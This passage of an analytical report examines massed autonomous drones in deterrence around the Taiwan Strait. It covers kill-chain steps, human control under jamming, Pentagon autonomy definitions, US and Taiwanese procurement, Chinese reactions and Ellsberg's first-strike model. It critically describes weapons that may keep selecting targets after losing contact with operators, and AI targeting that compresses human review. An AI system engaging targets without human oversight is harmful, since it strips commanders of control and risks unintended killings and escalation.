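# Massed low-cost autonomous drones in deterrence: human control, command and the risk of escalation

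## The forces, the command chain and the terms

Massed low-cost autonomous drones are uncrewed aircraft, boats or undersea vehicles that armed forces buy by the thousand and expect to lose in large numbers. Their software can do part of their work without human help. An uncrewed vehicle counts as a drone whether a person steers it remotely or its own software does. Planners call the cheaper kinds attritable, meaning that a commander can accept losing them. The buyers include the United States, through its Replicator programme, and Taiwan, through its own purchases. Both hope that such a force would deter China from attacking across the Taiwan Strait.

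Analysts disagree about whether such forces make a crisis steadier or more dangerous, and much of the disagreement is about control. Nobody can fly a thousand drones by hand, so people set the aims and limits and share the task with partly autonomous machines, which is called human-machine teaming. This depends on command and control, meaning the people, procedures and communications through which commanders direct forces and learn what they are doing. Communications are the weak point, because an enemy who cannot shoot down every drone may still be able to jam the radio signals that connect drones to their operators. *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'* (Harper, 2026) reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wants American forces to assume that autonomous systems will hunt them and that an enemy will jam them "across the spectrum".

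### A layered force in an invented strait

In a hypothetical case, a small state on the eastern shore of a strait 150 kilometres wide fears that its larger neighbour to the west will send an invasion fleet across. It cannot afford a navy to match, so it buys drones.

Reconnaissance drones fly over the middle of the strait in relays, carrying cameras and radar but no weapons. One-way attack drones wait behind them. These are small aircraft that carry a warhead and are destroyed when they hit. Some are loitering munitions, which can circle over an area for a long time before diving on a target. Explosive boats, which are low in the water and hard to detect on radar, sit in fishing harbours along the coast. Undersea vehicles patrol slowly and listen for propellers. Smart mines rest on the seabed nearest the landing beaches and compare the sound and magnetic trace of a passing hull with stored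 examples before they explode.

Each layer makes up for weaknesses in the others. Bad weather grounds small aircraft but does not disable mines. Boats carry much heavier charges than small aircraft, and undersea vehicles can listen for submarines that cameras cannot see. A fleet that shoots its way through the aircraft also has fewer missiles left for the boats.

Together, these sensors produce far more reports than a room of analysts could read, and most concern ferries and fishing boats. AI-enabled sensing software picks objects out of radar returns, images and sound recordings, matches reports from different sensors that belong to the same object, suggests what the object is, and puts the most worrying ones at the top of the list. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) places tools that aggregate data and detect patterns at the least autonomous end of a spectrum of military AI.

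Working systems already reach further up than that. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of such decision software: it takes in data of every kind, generates information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares a common picture with other users, and connects directly to existing combat systems. Its main example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses in all its regional commands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *Beyond Targeting* reports that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure measures labour and does not show whether the 20 made more or fewer mistakes than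 the 2,000.

### One contact, from detection to assessment

Shortly before dawn, a reconnaissance drone's radar picks up a vessel 40 kilometres out, heading east with its identification transponder off. The response has five steps: detect, identify, decide, strike and assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the same work into six (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), a sequence that officers call the kill chain. Planned air strikes go through a slower process that notionally takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the missions. That is too slow for a moving ship, and the doctrine notes that the whole chain may have to run in minutes for such targets.

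People do most of their detection work in advance, by deciding where the drones look and what counts as interesting. The U.S. Air Force warns commanders against sending out sensors without an idea of what they might collect. During the flight, the software separates a vessel's echo from the waves and reports its position. If jamming has cut the link, the drone may still detect the vessel but can't report it. It flies its programmed route and delivers the recording when it lands. Until then, the display in the command post shows an empty patch of sea, and a tired watch officer can easily conclude that no ships are there.

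Identification is harder. Under American doctrine, operators establish whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of craft it is, and then, where possible, its intent. The software compares the vessel's length, engine noise and outline with its library and gives a label, such as "landing ship, 91 per cent". An analyst looks at the image and either agrees or sends another drone for a better view. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which a figure like 91 per cent encourages. The vessel may also be a decoy that matches the library entry. Jamming is especially harmful at this step because the identification has to stay with a moving object. When the sensors lose the track, the U.S. Air Force tells its staff to identify the target again and perhaps to find it again. If the link returns after 12 minutes and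 the display now shows three vessels, any of them might be the landing ship.

The next step is deciding whether to strike. In American practice, the staff check the target against the law of war, the rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when force is allowed) and the list of places they may not strike. They also estimate the harm to bystanders, match a weapon to the target and obtain approval. This can be the longest step in the chain, so software firms have tried to speed it up. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such product. Once a human approves, Maven passes the target details and the order to fire straight to artillery units. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reading of internal documents, reports that the Pentagon approved a revised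 targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets.

Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, says that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and that AI can turn hours of work, sometimes days, into seconds. Both can be true, but a final decision may be a thorough review or a quick approval of a list, depending largely on the time available. Critics raised this concern at a Washington hearing in September 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that a compressed decision cycle brings more risk because staffs have less time to coordinate. It tells commanders to weigh risks including friendly fire, harm to non-combatants and two units attacking the same target.

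Jamming changes who decides whether to engage. A commander cut off from headquarters can wait, and perhaps lose the ship, or can use authority that headquarters delegated beforehand. American doctrine favours giving the authority to engage to whichever command post has the best information. In a heavily jammed strait, that post may be a small one, and its authority may rest on instructions written before the current situation developed.

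After the commander approves the attack, two explosive boats and four one-way drones set off. A person sends the order, watches any available video, and can call off the attack. Software steers the weapons, times them to reach the ship together, and guides each one through the last seconds. If the link fails on the way, the person can no longer intervene and may not be able to watch. Depending on their programming, the weapons then turn back, circle until contact returns, continue towards the ship stored in memory, or look for something that resembles it. Somebody chose among these behaviours before launch, possibly without thinking of it as a decision about the use of force.

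The next step is assessment. A one-way drone cannot report its own result, so a reconnaissance drone has to fly over the target and take pictures. Software compares the pictures from before and after the attack, and a person decides whether to attack again. Without the link, the defender does not know whether the weapons hit the landing ship, missed, or hit one of the other two vessels. It may send a second wave at a ship that is already sinking, or first learn of a mistake from the neighbour's news reports.

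### Who selected the target

Official definitions classify weapons only by how the target is selected. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains the definitions now used in most public debate. The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the Department of Defense directive, its software may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target at the end. Human Rights Watch (2023) puts remotely operated armed drones in this class. A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Since the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have been able to work this way when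 their operators switch on the automatic mode. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The directive treats supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, which is reasonable because being able to stop an attack is different from having chosen its target.

Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe human control by where the person stands in relation to a decision loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches these terms to the Pentagon's, but describes the match as rough. A human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, which cannot attack until the person picks the target. A human is "on the loop" with a supervised autonomous weapon, which attacks unless the person objects. "Out of the loop" is the common phrase for an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises.

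Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends largely on the words "specific groups". The Department of Defense means a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, and not a general class or type. A weapon ordered to sink "those four landing ships" is therefore semi-autonomous, but one ordered to sink "any landing ship" is not. The distinction is less clear once the target moves. In an example from Just Security, a swarm is sent against a particular tank formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time it arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks nearby that presumably belonged to the formation. The same problem arises with ships, which can also scatter.

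Some of the force in the strait falls outside these classes because the directive does not apply to mines or unarmed platforms. It therefore excludes the reconnaissance drones, even though their reports start every attack, and the smart mines, even though a mine that chooses which ship to explode under largely fits the definition of an autonomous weapon.

A loitering munition from the eastern shore can fall into any of three categories, depending on how it is used. It is a semi-autonomous weapon if an operator marks a particular ship on the screen and the munition flies out and hits it. It is a supervised autonomous weapon if it patrols a box of sea ten kilometres square and attacks any landing ship it recognises, while an operator watches the video and can abort the attack. If it has the same box and instructions but no radio, it is an unsupervised autonomous weapon. The airframe and warhead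 are the same in all three cases, and the code may be too. Jamming can also turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one in mid-flight, unless its designers have programmed it to stop when it loses contact with its operator.

The degree of human control over existing weapons is often unclear or disputed. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", and according to Just Security they could carry out an entire mission alone. Yet the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably fits the definition of an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon adopted much later. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones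 could adjust their flight after losing the pilot's signal. Russia's V2U can choose targets without an operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source. After a 2021 United Nations report on Libya, analysts disagreed about whether the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked retreating forces autonomously, which its manufacturer disputes. Wreckage and video seldom settle such disagreements, because the degree of human control depends on the orders given and the weapon's settings.

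The American rules on lost links used to be more explicit. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required that, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The matching paragraph of the 2023 directive omits this requirement, although the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies a similar limit. The 2023 text also requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to break off or seek the operator's input. A jammed weapon cannot contact the operator, so it would have to break off. But the clause does not require a weapon that is still within its time and area limits to do either.

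### Deterrence and escalation

The eastern state would much rather never use these weapons. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) takes a standard definition of deterrence from the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke: persuading an opponent that the costs or risks of an action outweigh its benefits. Deterrence by denial does this by making an attack likely to fail, for instance with boats, mines and drones that could sink the fleet before it landed. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm afterwards, whether or not the landing has succeeded, for instance by sending long-range one-way drones against the neighbour's refineries. A drone with enough range can serve either purpose, and the neighbour cannot tell which by looking at it.

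A force may deter well in quiet times and still be dangerous in a crisis. Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. If the eastern state keeps all its boats and launchers in four harbours, the neighbour could destroy most of them in the first hour. Because both sides know this, the neighbour has a reason to strike early, and the eastern state has a reason to launch before the neighbour strikes. Both reasons weaken if the eastern state scatters the same equipment among 200 fishing villages.

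Conflicts can escalate in three ways. Deliberate escalation is a choice to widen the conflict. For example, a defender who is losing at sea orders drones to attack ports on the neighbour's mainland, knowing the neighbour will see this as escalation. Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody intended. Software on an explosive boat might mistake a coastguard cutter for a landing ship and sink it, killing 30 sailors, and the neighbour retaliates. The sinking is an unintended engagement, meaning an attack on a person or object that the commander did not mean to attack, and the neighbour's retaliation is the escalation. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that crosses a line the actor did not know the other side held. Suppose the defender's undersea vehicles follow orders to cripple a submarine they have tracked for days. The neighbour counts that submarine as part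 of its second-strike force, the nuclear weapons able to survive a first attack and retaliate, and concludes that someone is trying to disarm it.

Better recognition software might have saved the cutter. It would have done nothing for the submarine, which the machines identified correctly.

Sacks uses an example close to the invented strait to show how autonomy affects deterrence. A defender blockades a stretch of sea with autonomous weapons that attack any foreign craft coming within a set distance, and an aggressor approaches with crewed ships. The outcome depends on whether the weapons will reliably do what their makers intend and whether the defender has convinced the aggressor that they will. If both conditions hold, the blockade is a tripwire, which Sacks considers the most stable case because each side knows what will happen if the line is crossed. If the aggressor is convinced but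 the weapons are unreliable, the defender is bluffing. If the weapons are reliable but the aggressor isn't convinced, the aggressor has to guess. If neither condition holds, both sides are guessing, and any deterrence comes from shared fear of what the machines might do.

The practical problem with this scheme is that the crew of an approaching ship cannot tell a working tripwire from a bluff. If the software is untested, the defender may not know either. Sacks suggests that openly switching weapons to autonomous mode could signal resolve. But the other side cannot see a setting inside a machine, so it has to take the defender's word for the change or infer it from a demonstration.

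Each kind of evidence on these questions has its own main weakness. Official plans and purchases show what governments intend, which may exceed what their forces can do. Theories reach opposite conclusions from plausible-sounding assumptions. Accident records come mostly from older, crewed systems. In experiments, people react to a hypothetical drone loss. Wargame results depend on the designers' rules, and the players know that nobody will die. Most tests of human supervision take place without an enemy. Incidents between states are few, and governments choose which to disclose. The wars in Ukraine and Iran show how forces use drones after deterrence has failed. Written rules show what governments have promised, but there is little public evidence of whether they comply.

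## What states plan and buy, and how rivals read it

The United States began openly buying such a force on 28 August 2023, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator Initiative. She promised thousands of attritable autonomous systems in the air, at sea and in other domains within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The stated purpose was deterrence. In a speech a few days later, quoted in the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, Hicks said she wanted China's leaders to weigh the risks of aggression every morning and conclude that "today is not the day".

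Replicator was mainly a faster way of buying drones. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, provided its main staff. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the programme approached more than 500 firms and gave contracts to over 30, three quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry. The Pentagon announced a first batch of vehicles in May 2024. In November it added more aircraft and boats, and software to help them work together. By then it had also started Replicator 2, which buys defences against other countries' small drones.

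The programme's deliveries are harder to establish. The Pentagon kept many of the systems it chose, and its plans for using them, secret, and most of the milestones it published are announcements and contracts. Press reports after the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds. Around the end of 2024, the Belfer Center credited the programme with significant progress, but it was judging the speed of purchasing and the growth of production capacity, not the number of drones in the field.

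The plan for using these drones is called Hellscape. Easton (2026), in *Crossing a Hellscape*, traces the term to the American military command for the Pacific, which first used it in August 2023, the month Replicator was launched. The plan would fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed aircraft, boats and undersea vehicles as an invasion fleet sets out. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who took over the command in 2024, told the *Washington Post* that year that the aim was to make the Chinese forces miserable for a month and so gain time for the rest of the American military. By his account, the drones would delay an invasion, but ships, bombers and missiles would still have to defeat it.

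A concept of this kind leaves out details a commander needs, such as how the drones would reach the strait. Many cheap drones have short ranges, so forces must either place them nearby before a war or carry them there under fire. The Belfer Center urges Indo-Pacific Command to choose between these options, and warns that production may stall without detailed plans for use. The center assumes that American intelligence would give enough warning of an attack. With less warning, the United States might not get its drones into the region in time.

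### American money and the new command

In 2025 the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which absorbed Replicator. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* puts the increase at 24,070 per cent.

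That percentage exaggerates the change, because other parts of the Pentagon were already buying drones. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reports that officials had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons in 2026. The 2027 requests total about $74.6 billion, between four and five times as much, although the categories do not match exactly. The 2027 total also includes other spending. Jules Hurst, who was performing the duties of the Pentagon's comptroller, said the largest part covers "contested logistics", meaning supply under attack, as well as autonomy and drones.

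The group's request is for research and development money, so dividing it by the price of a drone does not give the size of the future fleet. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped to present the budget, said that such money can buy equipment but that the department does not typically use it to buy a large lot of one item. Hurst called the group a "pathfinder" that tests companies' products and the software for coordinating them, while the services run many of the programmes themselves.

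Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion was in the ordinary budget request. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. Breaking Defense called relying on that bill a gamble, and by late November 2026 the gamble seemed to have failed. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said that Congress was out of time for reconciliation (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). Congress had not settled the ordinary appropriations for 2027 either, so the last full-year sum it had enacted for the group was the $225.9 million for 2026.

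The Senate Appropriations Committee has drafted a much smaller increase. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the group. If that $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, the group would have about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted, but almost 18 times as much as in 2026. The committee's draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated 15 November and had yet to go through the committee's markup, where members amend bills.

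The committee objected to the request's reliance on one-time money as well as its size. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that firms invest in factories when they expect orders every year, and that one-time money doesn't lead them to expect this. The committee also found that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it to contracts and other obligations. The objection to one-time money is especially strong for attritable drones, because a force that expects to lose them by the thousand needs factories that can replace them. A single year of heavy spending could leave the United States with a large stock of ageing drones and few working production lines.

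The Pentagon has begun to reorganise around drones. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would both buy drones and use them. It would have "service-like authorities" (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), which suggests powers over equipment and training that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. Each service would also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee had already put a similar command into its version of the annual defence authorisation bill (Novelly 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

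For now the command consists of a planning team called Project Agincourt. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which the team's leaders promise an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. They plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and to nominate a commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs a law, but the leaders write that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass one. Funding is also a problem. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money was to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill.

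The new command's Pentagon-approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the drones do. The mission doesn't specify whether the command would direct the drones itself in a war over Taiwan or hand them to Indo-Pacific Command. The choice matters for human control because the officers who set a weapon's limits before launch could end up in a different headquarters from those who understand the crisis in the strait.

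### Taiwan's drones and its divided legislature

On 18 June 2026 Taiwan's Cabinet proposed a special budget of NT$210 billion, about $6.6 billion, to buy domestically made drones over six years. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones* (2026) lists planned purchases of up to 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 uncrewed boats. The average is roughly $31,000 per vehicle, although a boat surely costs far more than a small aircraft.

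With 144 attack drones for every reconnaissance drone, the planned force seems designed for a short, intense fight near the coast in which most of the drones are lost. It relies on numbers to achieve deterrence by denial. The European Values Center's *Taiwan's Drone Gamble* describes the aim as saturating the battlefield and making the losses and risks of an attack too great for Beijing to take the island.

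Taiwan also has an industrial motive. Taiwan Security Monitor, a George Mason University project that followed an earlier version of the plan in March, thought it was best understood as an attempt to secure several years of domestic production. Producing drones at home would also serve Taiwan's defence, because China could cut the island off from foreign suppliers in a war. But a government might also want a drone industry for jobs and exports, and the budget does not separate these reasons.

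The drones became part of a long dispute between the government and an opposition that controls the legislature. In May the opposition cut NT$470 billion from a larger special defence budget, and the June proposal was meant to restore the drone money. On 27 August the legislature rejected that proposal and passed the opposition's own act. The act provides NT$240 billion over six years, Blanchard reported for Reuters, at NT$40 billion a year from the ordinary annual budget. Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026) notes that the total is a cap in principle and that the legislature may approve more.

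The opposition therefore voted for a larger but less certain sum than the government had requested, because legislators must review the spending plans and the money has to pass through the annual budget, which has become unreliable. Taiwan's 2026 budget passed on 14 August after a record delay of 266 days, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026). It included NT$63.4 billion of drone-related spending, but a manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory would still worry about the delay. Before the vote, the Taipei Times (2026) reported concerns about late funding and about whether the opposition's plan was constitutional.

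The government then tried another route, and on 3 September the Cabinet approved a supplementary budget request that included NT$55.9 billion for more than 40,000 attack drones, 600 reconnaissance drones and 100 boats in 2027. The attack drones would be about a fifth of the total in the June plan. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026) reports that Premier Cho Jung-tai had not yet decided whether to countersign the opposition's act, which the president cannot promulgate without the premier's signature. Cho had refused to sign several earlier opposition laws.

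The supplementary request also includes NT$900 million for the Taiwan Tactical Network, which would give front-line troops a shared picture of the battle. This is less than 2 per cent of the amount for the drones and boats, although other budgets also pay for command systems, so total spending on them is higher. Lieutenant General Huang Wen-chi, the defence ministry's head of strategic planning, has said that the forces need AI-enhanced command and surveillance systems to replace analogue equipment, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Taiwan could therefore receive tens of thousands of attack drones while it is still replacing the equipment its commanders would use to direct them.

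### China's own programmes

China publishes its total defence spending each year but does not break it down by type of weapon, so there are no comparable budget figures for its drones. Analysts rely heavily on what it chooses to display. At its October 2019 parade in Beijing, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, showed a stealthy uncrewed attack aircraft, the GJ-11, and an uncrewed undersea vehicle. The September 2025 parade included several more types of uncrewed combat aircraft and much larger undersea vehicles. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, a Chinese manufacturer exhibited the Jiutian, a large drone that can carry and release swarms of smaller ones. China has also converted old J-6 fighters, a 1950s design, into drones.

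A parade shows that China has built at least one convincing example of a machine, but not how many work or whether crews have practised using them together under jamming. Civilian industry provides stronger evidence about scale. Chinese firms dominate the world market for small commercial drones, and the Belfer Center expects China's industrial capacity and lower production costs to help it in any contest over numbers. Mass is therefore an odd advantage for Taiwan and the United States to seek, but the reasoning depends on geography. An invasion fleet has to cross open water in large ships, which the defender can attack with cheap weapons, whereas China's own cheap drones do not carry its army across.

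China also has extensive defences against drones, including anti-aircraft guns, jamming systems, and lasers and other directed-energy weapons. The Belfer Center thinks these would reduce the value of attritable semi-autonomous weapons, and points to Ukraine, where jamming and false satellite-navigation signals had made drones less effective since the late summer of 2024. It concludes that the need for fully autonomous weapons is becoming more urgent. If this is right, buyers will be strongly tempted to give up human control, because the easiest way to keep 200,000 drones useful under jamming is to let them continue without their operators.

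### Five years, and a blockade

The Belfer Center estimated that the fully autonomous weapons envisaged for Taiwan's defence were at least five years from operational maturity. These weapons would be more capable than existing ones such as the Harpy. They would have enough range to be useful around Taiwan and could complete whole missions without communications while applying the law of war and the rules of engagement.

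AI has advanced considerably since that estimate, so the software may arrive sooner than the Belfer Center expected. Several of the Center's other reasons for the estimate still apply. The machines must run their AI models on board because jamming would cut them off from distant computers, and the models use a lot of power. Developers also have little data from real Chinese exercises for training target recognition. They can generate synthetic data, but a model trained on simulated Chinese ships may misjudge real ones, and testing it on more simulated ships might not reveal the fault.

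The timing is awkward for the policy because five years from the end of 2024 is about the end of 2029, and the Belfer Center's benchmark is the view, common among American officials, that China wants to be able to invade by 2027. Between 2027 and 2029, the force in the strait would consist mostly of remotely operated and semi-autonomous weapons, which are the most exposed to jamming.

A second finding weakens the case for these weapons even if they arrive on time. The Belfer Center considers a blockade China's most likely strategy against Taiwan and doubts that the United States would use fully autonomous weapons to oppose one. In its scenario, China would begin with coastguard ships, maritime safety vessels and its maritime militia, a force of civilian boats under military direction. These would stop or harass shipping and cut off the island's trade while trying to avoid open combat. Navy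 warships would wait further out as a warning to other countries.

American leaders would then have to decide whether to send weapons whose choices they could not fully explain into waters crowded with merchant ships. If a drone sank a coastguard ship, the United States might have fired the first shot of the war. The Belfer Center expects leaders to limit autonomous systems to gathering intelligence and perhaps laying advanced smart mines. The exception for mines seems strange, since they can also sink the wrong ship.

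The Belfer Center cannot test this prediction about how politicians would act under pressure, but it is plausible, and Chinese planners can reason in the same way. A force that makes an invasion less attractive may leave a blockade as the better option for Beijing. Reconnaissance drones would still help Taiwan during a blockade by recording what Chinese ships did, and remotely operated boats might escort or supply merchant vessels. But most of the 208,200 attack drones in Taiwan's June plan would be of little use until someone decided to open fire.

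### Chinese reactions

Easton's study, which the China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College published in August 2026, examines how Chinese military sources responded to Hellscape and Replicator. In public, the response was contemptuous. A defence ministry spokesman said that Americans who advocated Hellscape should "prepare to burn in hell" and called them "extremely psychotic". The PLA's main media outlet called the United States a "paper tiger" and predicted that Taiwan's defenders would all be dead before American help arrived.

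Easton found that many Chinese military experts respected the basic idea of using large numbers of cheap drones and saw it as one of the keys to future war. Some also regarded Hellscape as a ploy to weaken China's resolve and force it into expensive countermeasures. The experts' proposed responses include laser weapons on ships, better intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacks on American supply lines. Such attacks would carry the fight well beyond the strait, possibly to bases in allied countries.

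Easton concludes that the authorities probably find the ideas disquieting but are not convinced that the United States has made them work. The second claim is easier to accept, because Chinese analysts can read about missed deadlines and unfunded requests in the American press. The first is weaker because it infers private worry from angry language, which officials who felt no worry might also use to please their superiors or to discourage people in Taiwan. The experts have interests too, since an engineer who wants money for shipborne lasers has a good reason to describe American drones as a serious threat. By contrast, *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, is a short factual report on the new American command, with no insults or commentary.

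The Belfer Center also warns that Replicator will feed a security dilemma, in which each side arms for its own safety and makes the other feel less safe. China might respond to American drones with more drones and more defences against them, which would push the United States to buy more. The Belfer Center fears that such a race could favour Beijing and that the tension could bring on the war Washington hopes to prevent. Easton's experts recommend some of the countermeasures this argument predicts, but it is difficult to show that Replicator caused any Chinese purchase. China paraded uncrewed attack aircraft and undersea vehicles four years before Hicks's announcement, and the war in Ukraine would have given it reason to buy more anyway.

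Plans and budgets are fairly good evidence of a government's intentions when they require difficult choices. The Pentagon largely avoided such choices in its $54.6 billion request by putting nearly all of it in a reconciliation bill, so it did not have to cut other programmes to make room. Taiwan's NT$63.4 billion is better evidence, since a divided legislature approved it. Signed contracts and delivered drones would be better still, but governments publish the least data on these.

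Even a full inventory could not establish that China was deterred, because that depends on why its leaders chose not to attack. If China does not invade Taiwan in 2027, Hellscape may have dissuaded its leaders, but they may also have feared American submarines or economic sanctions, doubted their own generals, or never intended to invade that year. A historian would need records of the leaders' discussions to determine the reason. Articles by Chinese military experts are the nearest public substitute, but an expert who takes the drones seriously could be arguing either for waiting or for buying more lasers to shoot them down.

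## Theories of how massed drones affect crisis stability

Outsiders can rarely find out why a government decided against an attack, so theorists start with assumptions about what leaders want and fear, then ask how a new kind of force might tempt them to act in a crisis. They disagree about massed drones. Some expect a large, dispersed force to make a crisis more stable, because an attacker could not destroy it in one strike or because constant surveillance would rule out surprise. Others expect drones to give an advantage to whoever strikes first, tempt commanders to use them before losing them, and distort the signals governments use to back away from war.

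Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, noted that scholars had written much about the law, ethics and engineering of autonomous weapons but comparatively little about stability. The literature has grown since then, but the evidence has not kept up. The political scientist Michael Horowitz still finds logical arguments on both sides and no empirical evidence to decide between them, at least for nuclear weapons (Horowitz 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*).

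### The first-strike model

A leader who wants peace can still have a reason to strike first if the other side seems about to attack. Ellsberg (1960) expressed this in a short piece of algebra in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. He was writing about all-out nuclear attack, but the reasoning applies to any first strike that would cripple the other side's forces.

Three numbers describe how a leader values the possible outcomes. W stands for continued peace, F for striking first, and S for suffering the other side's first strike. Suppose the leader thinks the other side will attack with probability p. Striking yields F. Waiting yields W if the other side holds back and S if it attacks, which averages out at (1 − p)W + pS. Striking therefore looks better when

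p > (W − F) / (W − S)

Ellsberg called the value on the right the "critical risk". The lower it is, the less suspicion it takes to start a war. The payoffs below are invented.

| Situation | W | F | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0 | −40 | −100 | 0.4 |
| The side disperses its own forces | 0 | −40 | −50 | 0.8 |
| The side buys a swarm suited to striking first | 0 | −20 | −100 | 0.2 |
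| The rival buys such a swarm | 0 | −40 | −160 | 0.25 |
| Peace itself gets worse | −20 | −40 | −100 | 0.25 |

In the starting case, a leader who puts the chance of attack at 30 per cent waits and one who puts it at 50 per cent strikes, although both would much rather have peace. If the eastern state in the invented strait moves its boats from four harbours to 200 fishing villages, it would lose half as much in a surprise attack. Its leaders then strike only if they are more than 80 per cent sure that an attack is coming. A swarm that could wreck the neighbour's airfields in one night instead lowers its owner's threshold for striking to just over 20 per cent. The neighbour's threshold also drops, even though it has bought nothing, because it now has more to lose by waiting.

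Ellsberg's example was a proposal to base intermediate-range missiles at fixed, poorly protected sites in Europe. Soviet bombers and missiles could have destroyed them on the ground, so the missiles would have done little to spoil a well-planned Soviet surprise attack. But they would have made an American first strike much more damaging, and so lowered both sides' threshold for striking first. Missiles on submarines raised that threshold. Drones parked in rows at a known airfield resemble the missiles proposed for Europe.

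The last row of the table concerns the value of peace, which can fall for reasons unrelated to weapons. Ellsberg noted that setbacks in a limited war, failing alliances or unrest at home can reduce it. For Beijing, a move by Taiwan towards formal independence might have the same effect. The threshold can therefore fall during a crisis even if neither side has moved any boats.

Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether two rational players could fall victim to their expectations about each other's expectations. Suppose both thresholds are 20 per cent. A faulty radar report leads the neighbour to put the chance of attack at 15 per cent, and it places its missile crews on alert. The eastern state sees the alert and raises its own estimate from 10 to 25 per cent, which is above its threshold. If both thresholds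 were 80 per cent, the same report would cause alarm but no attack. Ellsberg likewise thought that this interaction matters most when both thresholds are low.

Ellsberg modestly described the model as "a machine for asking useful questions". It has only two moves, attacking and waiting, so it cannot represent a blockade, a warning shot or the downing of one drone. It also treats a less terrible war only as an improvement, although a leader whose forces would survive a surprise attack may take greater risks in a dispute. And neither government knows the other's payoffs.

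### Denial by dispersed mass

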